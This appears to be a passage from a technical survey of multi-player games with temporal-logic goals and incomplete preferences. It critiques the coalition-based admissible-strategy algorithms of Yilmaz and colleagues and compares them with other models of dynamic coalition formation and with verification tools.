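All the players share one list of scLTL goals, but each ranks them in its own way and may leave some uncompared. Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024), in *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, give an example of such a partial order. Bob's robot bee has a limited battery and pollinates his tulips, daisies and orchids. Tulips have the shortest lives, so he most wants the bee to pollinate them first and then another type. He least wants it to pollinate only daisies, only orchids or nothing. Two outcomes rank in between, and he cannot compare them with each other: tulips alone, and two types of flower with the tulips not first.

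Temporal goals, unlike Bob's outcomes, can often be satisfied together. A robot that prefers cleaning the living room to cleaning the bedroom may have enough battery for both. Yilmaz and colleagues therefore compare runs only by their best satisfied goals, meaning those that no other satisfied goal beats. As printed, their rule makes one run at least as good as another if *each* of its best goals is at least as good as *some* best goal of the other run.

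This rule has two odd consequences. If a player cannot compare goals p and q, a run that satisfies only p ranks strictly above a run that satisfies both, because q is not at least as good as p. A run that satisfies no goals ranks at least as high as every other run, because it has no best goals that could fail the test. Both problems disappear if the rule instead requires that, for each best goal of the worse run, the better run has one at least as good. In their experiment, Yilmaz and colleagues do place runs that satisfy no goals last.

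Algorithms need a simpler measure than a partial order. Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu (2025) introduced one called *rank* in *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives*. Outcomes that no other outcome beats have rank 0. If we remove these, the outcomes that no remaining outcome beats have rank 1, and so on. Bob's best outcome has rank 0, the two that he cannot compare have rank 1, and the worst has rank 2.

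A strictly better outcome always has a lower rank, and two outcomes of equal rank are either equally good or incomparable. But an outcome of lower rank is not always better. If a player prefers v₁ to v₂ and v₃ to v₄, and makes no other comparisons, then v₃ has rank 0 and v₂ has rank 1, although the player does not prefer v₃ to v₂. If one outcome has a higher rank than another, it follows only that the first is not at least as good as the second. Yilmaz and colleagues mistakenly reverse this property when they write that a state of higher rank cannot be less preferred.

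The usual alternative is to describe a partial order with several numerical scores. Kulkarni and colleagues avoid this because it would require solving games with several objectives, which takes much more computation. They use a single number instead, which imposes an order on some outcomes that the player never compared.

### Dominance by the worst outcome

Yilmaz and colleagues compare two strategies by the least preferred outcomes each could lead to, considering everything the other players might do. One strategy dominates another if each of its least preferred outcomes is strictly better than some least preferred outcome of the other. A strategy is again admissible if no other strategy dominates it.

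The standard definition instead compares the two strategies against the same opponents, one combination of opposing strategies at a time. Neither definition is stricter than the other in general:

- Suppose a safe action always gives a fair outcome, while a gamble gives a good outcome if another player helps and a bad one otherwise. Under the standard definition, both are admissible, since each is better in one case. Under the definition of Yilmaz and colleagues, the safe action dominates the gamble, because fair is better than bad.
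- At the first door of the two-door game, player 2 can always push or always wait. Under the standard definition, pushing dominates waiting, because it opens the door if player 1 ever pushes. Under the definition of Yilmaz and colleagues, neither dominates, because the play may stay at s0 either way.

Their definition therefore suits cautious players, but it rules out little for players who depend on others. Waiting forever is admissible for player 2, so the leader cannot rely on player 2's help just because player 2 wants a, and has to make player 2 its partner. In rational synthesis, by contrast, player 1 needed no partner and only had to commit to pushing.

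With incomplete rankings, there is more than one way to compare worst outcomes. Kulkarni and colleagues, who study two players with opposite preferences, use a looser test, in which at least one worst outcome of the dominating strategy must be better than one of the dominated strategy, and none may be worse. Suppose one strategy can end in x or y and another always ends in z, and the player prefers x to z but cannot compare y with either. The first strategy dominates the second under the looser test, but not under the definition of Yilmaz and colleagues, because y is not better than z.

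### Maximal sure winning

To find admissible strategies, Yilmaz and colleagues look for *maximal sure winning* strategies. Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu devised this concept for two-player games in *Nash Equilibrium in Games on Graphs with Incomplete Preferences* (2024). Yilmaz and colleagues describe the concept in two ways that are not equivalent.

Their formal definition of a maximal sure winning strategy requires that, whatever the other players do, the strategy does at least as well as every alternative would against the same opponents. In a game without chance, this is a dominant strategy, and the heads or tails game has no dominant strategy. They then describe a maximal sure winning strategy as one whose worst possible rank is as low as the player can make it. Their proofs and algorithms use this second version, and so does the rest of this section.

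A maximal sure winning strategy is always admissible. If another strategy dominated it, each worst outcome of the other would be strictly better than some worst outcome of the original, and so would have a lower rank. The other strategy would then have a lower worst rank, which is impossible.

The converse is false. Suppose a player can choose only between x, which has rank 0, and y, which has rank 1 because of some better outcome that the player cannot bring about. If the player cannot compare x and y, choosing y is admissible but not maximal sure winning.

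Yilmaz and colleagues state in their introduction that they prove every game of this kind has an admissible strategy profile. They don't state this as a numbered theorem, but it follows from their results. There are finitely many ranks, so each player has a strategy whose worst rank is the lowest possible. Such a strategy is maximal sure winning and therefore admissible, and choosing one for each player gives an admissible profile.

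### What each player can secure alone

The first algorithm computes the *value* of each state for each player, which is the lowest rank the player can guarantee from there if everyone else is hostile. It works on the product game, whose states record which goals the play has satisfied so far. For one player, it proceeds as follows:

1. Take all the states whose rank for this player is at most k, starting with k = 0.
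2. Compute the states from which the player alone can force the play into this set, using the same backward computation as for ATL.
3. Give each of these states the value k, unless it already has a lower one.
4. Increase k by 1 and repeat, up to the highest rank.

In the two-door game, let the shared goals be F a and F b. Players 1 and 3 prefer F b to F a, while player 2 likes both equally. All three prefer either goal to nothing. The values are then:

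| State | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| s1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| s2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At s0, no player can open the door alone, so none can guarantee anything better than staying there. At s1, the play has already satisfied F a, but players 1 and 3 still need each other to improve on that.

### Searching backwards for partners

The second algorithm looks for a strategy with which the leader reaches a state of rank at most l. It keeps a *coalition value* for every other player at every state, which is the worst rank that player may end up with if the leader carries out the plan. At first, these are the values from the first algorithm. With some corrections to the printed version, the steps are:

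1. Let W be the set of states whose rank for the leader is at most l.
2. For each state outside W from which one round can lead into W, list the leader's possible announcements that force the play into W, whatever the remaining players do.
3. Discard an announcement if the partner could guarantee a lower rank alone from the current state than the worst coalition value it might have in the next state.
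4. If any announcement is left, add the state to W. Update each player's coalition value there to the worst rank that any of the remaining announcements might bring.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until W stops growing.

If W now contains the initial state, the leader has its strategy. Otherwise the procedure restarts with a higher l. Step 4 takes the worst case because the leader may choose any remaining announcement, and the other players do not know in advance which.

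In the two-door game with l = 0, W starts as {s2}. At s1, players 1 and 3 can force the play into s2 by pushing. Alone, player 3 can guarantee only rank 1, but with player 1 it would get rank 0, so it accepts and s1 enters W. At s0, players 1 and 2 can force the play into s1. Player 2 also improves from rank 1 to rank 0, so it accepts and s0 enters W. The resulting strategy is to partner with player 2 at s0 and player 3 at s1.

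Suppose that player 2 can also leave s0 on its own through a side exit, which leads to a room labelled c where the play stays. Suppose also that player 2 prefers F c to the other goals. It then refuses to open the first door, because it can guarantee rank 0 from s0 but would have only rank 1 after opening the door. Step 3 discards the proposal, and the leader can no longer force b.

The acceptance rule breaks ties in the leader's favour. A player 3 who is indifferent between all outcomes still accepts at the second door, because pushing leaves it no worse off. In non-cooperative rational synthesis, this indifference was enough to defeat player 1.

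Ties matter most for players who can achieve nothing alone, because they accept every proposal. Suppose the leader and a partner each have a task that requires both of them. The partner must help with the leader's task even if it gets nothing in return, because it could not have guaranteed itself anything better. Once the leader has achieved its goal, the algorithm has no further plan for the leader, so the partner can count only on what it can achieve alone. The model has no way to make the leader help in return.

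### The printed algorithm and its running time

The pseudocode that Yilmaz and colleagues print for the second algorithm does not quite match their explanation:

- It resets the counter for W at the start of every pass, so it would keep looking one round back from the original set. In the two-door game, it would find s1 but never s0.
- When it computes what a player outside the coalition can secure, it minimises the partner's coalition value instead of that player's own.
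- It stores new values only for players outside the coalition, although a later line needs the partner's value too.
- If it fails for one target rank, it returns the message that no admissible strategy exists. A higher target may still succeed, and the highest always does because W then contains every state from the start.

They also don't define the operation that finds the states one round back from W. They describe these both as states from which the leader can "enforce" a visit to W and as states where a joint action can lead to one. Step 2 uses the first, stricter reading because only that reading gives the leader a guarantee.

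Their time bound for the second algorithm is proportional to

r · |V| · (|A₁| + |A₁||A₂| + … + |A₁||A_N|)

where r is the leader's highest rank, |V| is the number of states in the product game, N is the number of players, and |Aᵢ| is the number of actions of player i. The bracket counts the leader's possible announcements in one state. It grows only in proportion to the number of players, because the leader has at most one partner.

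However, the bracket leaves out the other players' responses, which the algorithm needs to find the worst next state. With ten players and two actions each, the leader has 2 announcements without a partner and 36 with one. For each of the 36, the other eight players have 256 possible responses, and this number grows exponentially with the number of players. The bound also assumes that the algorithm examines each state once for each target rank. If every announcement fails at a state in one pass, the algorithm may need to examine that state again in a later pass, which can add another factor of |V|.

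With these corrections, the algorithm still runs in time polynomial in the size of the product game if the input lists the next state for every joint action. But the product game may be very large, because each goal's automaton can be huge and the automata's sizes multiply. Even with three automaton states per goal, ten goals can require 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations for each state of the original game. Sharing one list of goals helps, because a single automaton can then track progress for any number of players, who differ only in how they rank its states.

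### Three arms and four blocks

Yilmaz and colleagues test the procedure on three robot arms that move blocks around a table with three locations. Arm 1 is the leader and controls block B1, arm 2 controls B2, and arm 3 controls B3 and B4. In each round, an arm can do nothing, pick up one of its blocks or put down a block it holds. If several arms choose the same location, arm 1 has priority, then arm 2, then arm 3.

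Three labels describe the table:

- e₁: B1 is on B3, or B1 and B2 are at locations 2 and 3.
- e₂: two blocks form a stack at location 3.
- e₃: B4 is on B1.

The shared goals are

- φ₁ = F(e₁ ∧ F e₂), which requires e₁ and then, at the same time or later, e₂;
- φ₂ = ¬e₂ U e₃, which requires e₃, with no e₂ before it;
- φ₃ = F(e₃ ∧ F e₂), which requires e₃ and then, at the same time or later, e₂.

Arms 1 and 2 have the same preferences and put φ₁ first, while arm 3 puts φ₃ first. A run that satisfies only φ₁ has rank 0 for arms 1 and 2, and rank 1 for arm 3. If no goal has been satisfied, the rank is 3 for every arm.

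The paper presents two sequences of coalitions, and each gives the leader rank 0. "Values alone" lists what arms 1, 2 and 3 can each guarantee without help, and "coalition values" lists what arms 2 and 3 can expect under the leader's plan.

| Sequence | State | Label | Values alone | Coalition values | Next partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | S0 | none | 3, 3, 3 | 0, 1 | arm 2 |
| A | S1 | none | 3, 3, 3 | 0, 1 | arm 2 |
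| A | S2 | e₁ | 3, 3, 3 | 0, 1 | arm 3 |
| A | S3 | none | 3, 3, 3 | 0, 1 | arm 2 |
| A | S4 | e₂ | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1 | – |
| B | S0 | none | 3, 3, 3 | 0, 1 | arm 3 |
| B | S1 | none | 3, 3, 3 | 0, 0 | arm 3 |
| B | S2 | e₁ | 3, 3, 3 | 0, 0 | arm 2 |
| B | S3 | none | 3, 3, 3 | 0, 0 | arm 3 |
| B | S4 | e₁, e₃ | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | – |

In sequence A, arms 1 and 2 pick up their blocks, put them down at locations 2 and 3, pick them up again and stack them at location 3. This satisfies φ₁ but neither of the other goals. In sequence B, arms 1 and 3 perform most of the actions, moving B1 and B4, and finish with B4 on top of B1 at location 3.

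Both sequences begin in the same state, where arm 3's coalition value is 1 because the leader might choose sequence A. After the first round of sequence B, the value falls to 0.

According to Yilmaz and colleagues, sequence B satisfies all three goals. The printed labels satisfy only φ₂, because φ₁ and φ₃ both need e₂, which never appears. It seems to have been left out of the last label, since B1 and B4 form a stack at location 3 and e₂ therefore holds there by definition. With e₂ added, the sequence satisfies all three goals.

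### Does switching partners help?

Yilmaz and colleagues argue that the leader needs dynamic coalitions to achieve φ₁ because, with either fixed partner, the remaining arm could interfere. For the fixed pair of arms 1 and 2, they cite the leader's value of 3 at S2, but this is what arm 1 can guarantee alone, not with arm 2. Testing their claim would require running the backward computation for each fixed pair, as we did for the two-door game.

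Their explanation for the change of partner in sequence A is also puzzling. They write that the leader must stop arm 3 from picking up a block, to avoid a stack of two blocks at location 3. But φ₁ requires such a stack next. A more plausible danger is that arm 3 might add a third block to the stack.

The comparison also leaves out the fixed coalition of all three arms, which could carry out either sequence, just as all three players of the two-door game can force b together. Switching partners is therefore an advantage over fixed pairs, but not over a larger coalition that stays together. It does mean that the leader needs the consent of only one other player in each round.

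### Do shared preferences lead to cooperation?

In sequence B, the leader teams up with arm 3 in three rounds out of four, although their preferences conflict, and with arm 2 only once, although their preferences are the same. Yilmaz and colleagues conclude that aligned preferences do not always encourage cooperation and that conflicting preferences do not always lead to adversarial behaviour. One example is enough to refute "always". But two runs in one domain cannot show how often the intuition fails, and the details of these runs weaken even the example:

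- The leader gets rank 0 in both sequences, so it has no reason to prefer either. The number of rounds with each partner depends on an arbitrary choice between them.
- In the first four states of both sequences, arms 2 and 3 can guarantee only rank 3 alone, which is the worst there is. They therefore have to accept every proposal, and the acceptance test never affects the result.
- In the third round of each sequence, the partner does nothing, while the arm outside the coalition picks up a block that the plan needs. Being a partner is therefore not the same as helping.
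- Arms 1 and 3 rank the goals differently, but their favourite goals are compatible, since a single run can satisfy both.

A better test would include players with something to lose, like player 2 with the side exit, and vary how much their preferences agree.

In their 2024 paper on two-player, turn-based games, Kulkarni and colleagues distinguish preferences that agree fully, agree partly or are opposed. When preferences agree partly, they find that the Nash equilibria also depend on whether a player needs the other's help to reach a better outcome and whether the other is willing to give it. In the blocks world, every arm needs help, and the acceptance rule makes the arms willing to give it.

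### One leader, one partner

The result depends on who leads. If player 2 led the two-door game, player 2 could pair with player 1 or player 3, but neither pair could open the second door. If player 3 led, no available pair could open the first door. All three players are happy with b, but only player 1 can force it as leader. The model does not specify how the players choose a leader, or whether another player could make a competing offer.

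Because the leader can have only one partner in each round, it cannot take any step that needs three players. If opening the first door took all three players, the leader could not force a, even though everyone wants it. Yilmaz and colleagues reply that a player can stand for a whole group, as when the head of a university laboratory works with one group of students at a time. But this fixes the groups before the game starts and assumes that each acts as one. Letting the leader choose any set of partners would remove the restriction, but in a game with n players the leader would have up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets to consider.

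Using scLTL also limits players' possible goals. Player 2 can have the goal ¬b U c, which requires that b not happen until c has happened, but not the goal G ¬b, which requires that b never happen. The leader therefore never faces a partner who refuses to help because its goal is to prevent an outcome forever.

The leader must also know how the other players rank the goals, since the algorithm uses their rankings to predict which proposals they will accept. The meaning of a missing comparison also matters. Yilmaz and colleagues treat it as incomparability, whereas *Reasoning about Temporary Coalitions and LTL-definable Ordered Objectives* (2020) treats unrelated runs as equally good.

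### When moves can fail

The coalition model assumes that every joint action has only one possible result. Yilmaz and colleagues leave chance for future work, but Kulkarni and colleagues (in the 2025 paper on sequential decision making) already compute ranks in games with chance where two players have opposite preferences. They replace "can force" with "can achieve with probability one". Their procedure takes time quadratic in the size of the product game and linear in the highest rank.

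In the paper's example, drone A has to deliver three packages on a five-by-five grid while drone B tries to stop it. Each move reaches the intended cell with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends in a neighbouring one. Drone A would rather deliver package 1 than only package 2 or only package 3, and would rather deliver both 2 and 3 than just one of them. From some starting cells, it can guarantee rank 0. From others, drone B can prevent every delivery, which leaves drone A with rank 3. A designer can use this result to decide where drone A should start.

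Ranks are less useful if no good outcome is certain, because plans with the same worst case can still differ in how likely each outcome is. Rahmani and colleagues, who study a single decision-maker, instead compare the probabilities of sets of outcomes. Under one of their criteria, a plan is at least as good as another if, for every outcome x, it is at least as likely to produce x or something better.

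Suppose two plans for Bob's bee each have a 50% chance of his favourite outcome and a 20% chance of the worst. The remaining 30% is the chance of tulips alone under one plan, and of two types with the tulips not first under the other. Bob cannot compare these two outcomes, so neither plan is better by this criterion. A coalition model with chance would need a rule for whether a partner accepts a proposal that it cannot compare with staying out.

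## How else have changing coalitions been modelled?

In the leader-based procedure, one player picks a partner in every round. Other models have no leader. They differ in who can change the coalitions, when this happens and how far ahead the players look:

| Model | Who changes the coalitions? | When? | What do players foresee? | What counts as stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic of temporary coalitions | Whoever writes the formula specifies them | In any round | Whatever the formula requires | Whatever the formula requires |
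| Coalition improvement | Any group whose members all gain | Between plays | Only the next play | A strong Nash equilibrium |
| Farsighted formation | Any coalition that can make the move | In each period, or during negotiation | All later moves | A state that no coalition wants to leave, given what would follow |
| Moves on a graph | One player, if the group it joins agrees | One move after another | Only the new group | No player has a move that both sides want |

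Only the logic deals with temporal goals. In the other models, players rank final outcomes or coalitions, or receive a payoff in each period.

### A logic that names coalitions

The ATL* formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ commits the coalition C to one joint strategy for the rest of the play. In *Reasoning about Temporary Coalitions and LTL-definable Ordered Objectives*, Dimitar Guelev instead describes plans in which the coalitions can change. For every history, a plan prescribes a joint action and divides the players into coalitions. In the two-door game, for example, a plan could have everyone always push, with the coalitions {1,2} and {3} at s0, and {1,3} and {2} from then on.

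Nothing in the game records who is allied with whom, so the logic adds propositions that do. For a plan s and a set of players C, the proposition s_C is true at a state if, in the round just played, s made C a coalition and its members acted as planned. The logic evaluates these propositions on the tree of all histories, where each node also records the past actions.

The underlying language is quantified CTL*. CTL* extends LTL with "on every run" (∀) and "on some run". The quantified version adds "there is a way to choose where p is true, such that …". Because the propositions s_C describe a plan, quantifying over them quantifies over plans, including their coalitions.

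Take the sentence "there is a plan in which player 1 works with player 2 until the first door opens, and then with player 3 until the second one opens, and the plan works whatever the outsider does". In the logic, it becomes

∃s ( plan(s) ∧ ∀( G X (s₁ ∨ s₁₂ ∨ s₁₃ ∨ s₁₂₃) → (X s₁₂) U (a ∧ ((X s₁₃) U b)) ) )

∃s is short for one quantifier per set of players, and plan(s) ensures that every player is always in exactly one coalition. The part before the arrow selects the runs on which player 1's current coalition always follows the plan. On those runs, the coalition {1,2} must act in every round until a, and {1,3} in every round from then until b. The plan described above makes the sentence true at s0.

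The sentence does not require that players 2 and 3 *want* to take part, as Guelev points out for formulas of this kind. The logic expresses willingness with a preference operator, where φ <ᵢ ψ means that player i prefers every possible continuation satisfying ψ to every one satisfying φ. For example, G ¬a <₂ F a means that player 2 wants the first door to open. The modeller still has to decide how such preferences determine which coalitions form, whereas the leader-based procedure has a fixed acceptance rule.

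One of Guelev's examples shows why coalitions of self-interested players may be temporary. Players 1 and 2 are enemies, but each cares even more about staying alive. Player 1 ranks the outcomes, from worst to best, as only player 1 dying, both dying, neither dying, and only player 2 dying. If they have a common enemy, player 3, they may join forces against player 3. Once player 3 is dead, the outcomes in which player 3 survives are no longer possible, and player 1 ranks the remaining outcomes as in the two-player case. Players 1 and 2 are then enemies again, although neither has changed their preferences.

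### Its core and its dominant strategies

Guelev uses the logic to define versions of the core and of dominant strategies for temporary coalitions. Both are much stricter than the usual definitions, and Guelev does not claim that they are the only reasonable versions.

This version of the core describes a set of runs, θ*. If some other plan produces a run outside θ*, every player must strictly prefer the runs in θ* to runs that satisfy the same goals as that run. In the two-door game, the only non-empty set that meets this condition is the set of all runs. Player 2 is indifferent between the halfway run and a run that reaches b, and players 1 and 3 are indifferent between the halfway run and one that stays at s0, so a set that meets the condition must contain all three runs or none of them. The standard core, however, excludes the runs that stay at s0. The condition on θ* also compares only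 complete plans for all the players, so it does not test what a smaller coalition could force.

A plan is dominant for player i if every other plan either gives i the same coalitions and actions or guarantees i strictly less. A plan guarantees what i achieves when i's current coalition always follows it, whatever the other coalitions do. Player 1 has no dominant plan in the two-door game. For any plan that guarantees b, another plan waits a few extra rounds and then also guarantees b, so it is not strictly worse. Fisman and colleagues, by contrast, allow a dominant strategy to tie with other strategies.

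Model checking for quantified CTL* is decidable on the trees of histories that finite games produce, and so is checking whether a formula is true on all such trees. Both problems remain decidable with the preference operator if each player's preferences divide the runs into finitely many classes that LTL formulas can define, because each use of the operator can then be replaced with a finite list of known comparisons.

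Guelev also gives two sets of axioms for the operator, one with and one without the assumption of such a finite list of classes. Both are complete relative to CTL*, meaning they suffice to prove every valid formula if we take the valid formulas of CTL* as given. The second result does not cover quantified propositions, so it does not apply to statements such as "there is a plan". Guelev gives no bound on the running time. The formulas can also be very large because each plan needs a proposition for every set of players, or 8 propositions for three players and 1,024 for ten.

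### Revising strategies between plays

Coalitions can also change when players repeat the same game and adjust their strategies after each play. *Dynamics and Coalitions in Sequential Games* (Brihaye, Geeraerts and colleagues, 2017) studies this process for finite game trees. Each branching point belongs to one player, who chooses a branch, and each leaf has an outcome. Players rank these outcomes instead of having temporal-logic goals.

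A revision is a *lazy improvement* if it meets two conditions:

- Everyone who changes strategy prefers the new outcome to the old one.
- They change their choices only at points that the new play reaches.

Laziness stops players from combining a useful change with arbitrary changes elsewhere in the tree. Without it, revisions may go on forever even if only one player revises at a time.

For example, suppose player 1 can decline a joint project (outcome x) or start it. If player 1 starts it, player 2 can either share the proceeds (z) or keep them (y). Player 1 likes z best, then x, then y. Player 2 likes y best, then z, then x. At first, player 1 declines, and player 2 would keep the proceeds if the project started.

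1. Both players prefer z to x, so they revise together. Player 1 now starts the project and player 2 shares.
2. Player 2 prefers y to z, and switches to keeping the proceeds.
3. Player 1 prefers x to y, and goes back to declining. This is where they began.

The revisions can go round this cycle forever. If player 2 instead ranked z above y, they would stop after the first revision.

Revision stops exactly at the strong Nash equilibria, because a group that can gain by deviating can also do so lazily. The game above has none. If only one player may revise at a time, lazy improvement always stops at a Nash equilibrium, provided no player's preferences are cyclic. *On the Termination of Dynamics in Sequential Games* (Brihaye, Geeraerts and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of cyclic preferences. A commuter takes the fastest transport unless a more comfortable option is less than five minutes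 slower. From most to least comfortable, the options are the car, which takes 18 minutes, the bus, which takes 14, and the underground, which takes 10. The commuter therefore prefers the car to the bus, the bus to the underground, and the underground to the car.

Coalitions need a stronger condition. If nobody is indifferent between any two outcomes, revision stops in every game tree exactly when no two players both prefer c to b while one ranks a third outcome a below both and the other ranks it above both. The example contains this pattern, with y as a, x as b and z as c. For two players who may be indifferent between outcomes, the rankings must also avoid a second pattern, in which one player ranks four outcomes w < x < y < z, while the other considers w and y equally good and prefers them to x and z, which are also equally good.

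When nobody is indifferent and the pattern is absent, revision stops because the outcomes can be sorted into layers. Everyone prefers any outcome in a higher layer to any outcome in a lower one. Within a layer, any two players have either the same ranking or exactly opposite ones. No group revises to an outcome in a lower layer, so the outcomes eventually stay in one layer. There, the players form two teams with opposite interests, so members of different teams never gain together. Each team therefore behaves like a single player, and revisions by one player at a time must stop.

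With three or more players and some indifference, the exact condition for revision to stop is not known. The 2017 paper states that the existence of layers is enough. The 2018 version also requires that, within each layer, the ties can be broken so that any two players again have the same ranking or opposite ones. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose each of three players has a different favourite among three outcomes and is indifferent between the other two. No way of breaking the ties meets the condition, but each change of outcome benefits only one player, so no coalitions form and revision still stops.

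Avoiding the patterns is necessary, but it is not enough. In a counterexample by Brihaye and colleagues, players 1, 2 and 3 can each in turn end the game or pass it on:

- Player 1 can end it at w, and player 2 at x. Player 3 chooses between y and z.
- Player 1 ranks x < w < y, and considers y and z equally good.
- Player 2 considers w and y equally good, x and z equally good, and the second pair better.
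- Player 3 considers x and w equally bad, and ranks z above them and y highest.

All three players gain by moving from w to z. Player 3 then switches to y, player 2 to x and player 1 back to w.

The two-door game becomes a finite tree if the players act one after another and have one chance at each door. Suppose player 1 pushes at the first door and nobody else would push anywhere. After the first play, player 2 switches to pushing, because this achieves a. After the second play, players 1 and 3 both switch to pushing at the second door, and revision stops because everyone wins. But if nobody pushes at the start, players 1 and 2 will not agree to open just the first door, since player 1 gains nothing from a, so all three players have to revise at once. If player 1 looked further ahead, it would open the first door to work with player 3 later.

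### Players who foresee later coalitions

Konishi and Ray (2003), in *Coalition formation as a dynamic process*, model this kind of foresight. Their model has finitely many states, a list of the moves each coalition can make from each state, and a payoff uᵢ(x) that player i receives in every period spent at x. A process gives the probability p(x, y) of moving from x to y. A player's value at a state is the payoff there plus the discounted value of what follows:

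vᵢ(x) = uᵢ(x) + δᵢ · Σ_y p(x, y) vᵢ(y)

The discount factor δᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 for a patient player. A process is an equilibrium if two conditions hold at every state:

- Any move that may happen leaves every member of some coalition at least as well off as before, and the coalition has no other move that is better for all its members.
- If some coalition has a move that makes all its members strictly better off, the process moves on, and a move of this kind has a positive probability.

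All the values come from the process itself, so every coalition takes into account what later coalitions will do.

In the two-door game, let players 1 and 2 be able to move from s0 to s1, and players 1 and 3 from s1 to s2. Each player receives 1 in every period in which their goal has been achieved. If the process moves on at both doors and every discount factor is 0.9, the values are:

| State | Payoffs per period | Values for players 1, 2 and 3 |
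|---|---|---|
| s0 | 0, 0, 0 | 8.1, 9, 8.1 |
| s1 | 0, 1, 0 | 9, 10, 9 |
| s2 | 1, 1, 1 | 10, 10, 10 |

Player 1 now gains by opening the first door with player 2, because this brings the partnership with player 3 closer. This is the only equilibrium process. If the process ever stayed at s1, players 1 and 3 could both do better by moving on, so players 1 and 2 can count on that move when deciding what to do at s0.

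Foresight can also break up an agreement. In an example by Konishi and Ray, three players get 2 each per period if they all stay together. Players 1 and 2 get 3 each as a pair, players 2 and 3 get 4 and 1 respectively, and all other coalitions get nothing. The standard core excludes the coalition of all three because players 1 and 2 would both gain by leaving it. However, a farsighted player 1 may not want to leave with player 2, who would soon abandon player 1 for player 3. The large coalition still breaks up if player 2's discount factor is above 1/2, because player 2 then gains by leaving alone, getting nothing for one period, and joining player 3 for a payoff of 4 in every later period.

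Konishi and Ray prove that an equilibrium process always exists, although it may have to be random or cyclic. They also relate these processes to the core in games where a coalition's payoffs do not depend on how the other players group themselves. If the players in such a game are patient enough and a process without randomness has a single final state, that state is in the core. Conversely, a core state is the single final state of some such process if no coalition can make one member better off without making another worse off. Processes with several final states may end outside the core.

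### Agreements that depend on history

Konishi and Ray's processes depend only on the current state. Vartiainen (2010), in *Dynamic Coalitional Equilibrium*, shows that if a process may also depend on history, there is always an equilibrium without randomness that ends in an agreement. In this version, the players negotiate until nobody challenges the current proposal, and then carry it out. They care only about the final agreement, not how long it takes to reach.

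Vartiainen's main example has the same structure as the game with an empty core from the section on numerical payoffs. In that game, the outcomes R, B and Y give the players (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2). Players 2 and 3 can replace R with B, players 1 and 3 can replace B with Y, and players 1 and 2 can replace Y with R.

Suppose first that the process depends only on the current proposal. If B is final, players 2 and 3 want to replace R with it. If B would be replaced by Y, player 2 would end up with 0 instead of 1, so R has to be final. Final and temporary proposals must therefore alternate around the circle, which is impossible with three proposals.

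Vartiainen solves this by giving the process two phases. In the first phase, the current proposal is final. If a coalition replaces it anyway, the second phase begins, in which the next coalition replaces the new proposal and the process returns to the first phase. For example, if players 2 and 3 replace R with B, players 1 and 3 replace B with Y, which is then final. Player 2 would be worse off with Y than with R, so does not agree to the first change. Players 1 and 3 are willing to make the second change because both prefer Y to B. The two phases give six combinations of proposal and phase, so final and temporary proposals can alternate. Any of the three outcomes can then be the agreement, depending on which proposal comes first.

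Vartiainen also gives a procedure that finds all the possible agreements in finite time. These agreements all belong to Chwe's largest consistent set, an earlier concept in which an outcome is stable if every deviation from it might lead to a stable outcome that some deviator does not prefer to the original. Foresight does not guarantee efficiency, and in one of Vartiainen's examples every equilibrium leads to an inefficient outcome.

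### One player at a time on a graph

*Individually Stable Dynamics in Coalition Formation over Graphs* (Fanelli, Gourvès and colleagues, 2024; published at a conference in 2025) studies players without foresight. The players are the vertices of a graph, and each coalition must be connected. In each step, one player may move to another coalition if the player prefers it and none of the new coalition's members object. If the player's departure disconnects the old coalition, it splits into its connected parts.

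These moves can go round in circles even in a triangle. Suppose a only wants to be with b, b with c, and c with a. Starting from {a, c} and {b}, player a joins b, then b leaves to join c, and then c leaves to join a. For each type of graph, Fanelli and colleagues look for the broadest class of preferences that guarantees an end to the moves:

| Graph | Preferences for which the moves always end |
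|---|---|
| Graph with a cycle | None of the classes studied |
| Tree | Each neighbour in the coalition adds a fixed, non-negative value, and other members add nothing |
| Path | Joining a larger coalition that contains the old one is never worse |
| Star | No coalition is worse than being alone |

Even when the moves are certain to end, there may be many of them. With the preferences listed for trees, n players on a path need at most 2n² moves, but on some trees the number can be exponential.

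### When payoffs depend on how the game is then played

Fanelli and colleagues assume that a player's utility depends only on the members of their own coalition. In the two-door game, no fixed ranking of partners is right for player 1 at both doors, and opening the first door benefits player 1 only if player 3 helps later. Fanelli and colleagues mention work by Boehmer, Bullinger and Kerkmann in which utilities change with the history of past coalitions, but here utilities would have to change with the state of the game and with future partnerships.

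Konishi and Ray take later partnerships into account but assign each state a fixed payoff. With a temporal goal, the value of a state can depend on how the play reached it. For co-safe goals, applying the model to the product game solves this problem.

Discounting is harder to reconcile with LTL. It rewards reaching b sooner, which makes no difference to a player with the goal F b. It also gives almost no weight to the distant future, on which a goal like G F a depends. Vartiainen avoids discounting, but assumes that the players know what each agreement is worth. If they still have to play a game after they agree, they must work out how that game will go before they can know this.

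In both economic models, a coalition's move always succeeds, but in a concurrent game the next state may also depend on what the outsiders do. When Konishi and Ray apply their model to games with simultaneous actions, they keep the outsiders' actions fixed while a coalition changes its own, and suggest that a temporary binding agreement might justify this.

The guarantees for lazy improvement likewise depend on players moving in turn. If two people repeatedly play heads or tails and the loser changes their choice after each play, the revisions never stop, even though only one player revises at a time and neither has cyclic preferences. Those two conditions would be enough to make revision stop in a finite game tree.

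## What can software compute, and what can be learned when the game is unknown?

Several of the algorithms described so far exist as software. The main tools are MCMAS, EVE, PRALINE and PRISM-games, and all of them need a complete description of the game. If nobody knows the transition probabilities, players can learn strategies by trial and error, and a designer can test those strategies statistically.

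### Four tools

MCMAS is a model checker from Imperial College London, which lists 1.3.0 as the latest public release. Its input language, ISPL, describes each player by a set of local states, the actions available in each, and a rule for how joint actions change them. MCMAS checks ATL formulas and formulas about what players know. Imperial College London's *Extensions for MCMAS* offers two experimental versions for Strategy Logic:

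- MCMAS-SL[1G] covers one-goal Strategy Logic, which includes ATL* but cannot compare two runs, as the definition of Nash equilibrium requires.
- MCMAS-SLK covers Strategy Logic with added knowledge operators, so it can express Nash equilibrium.

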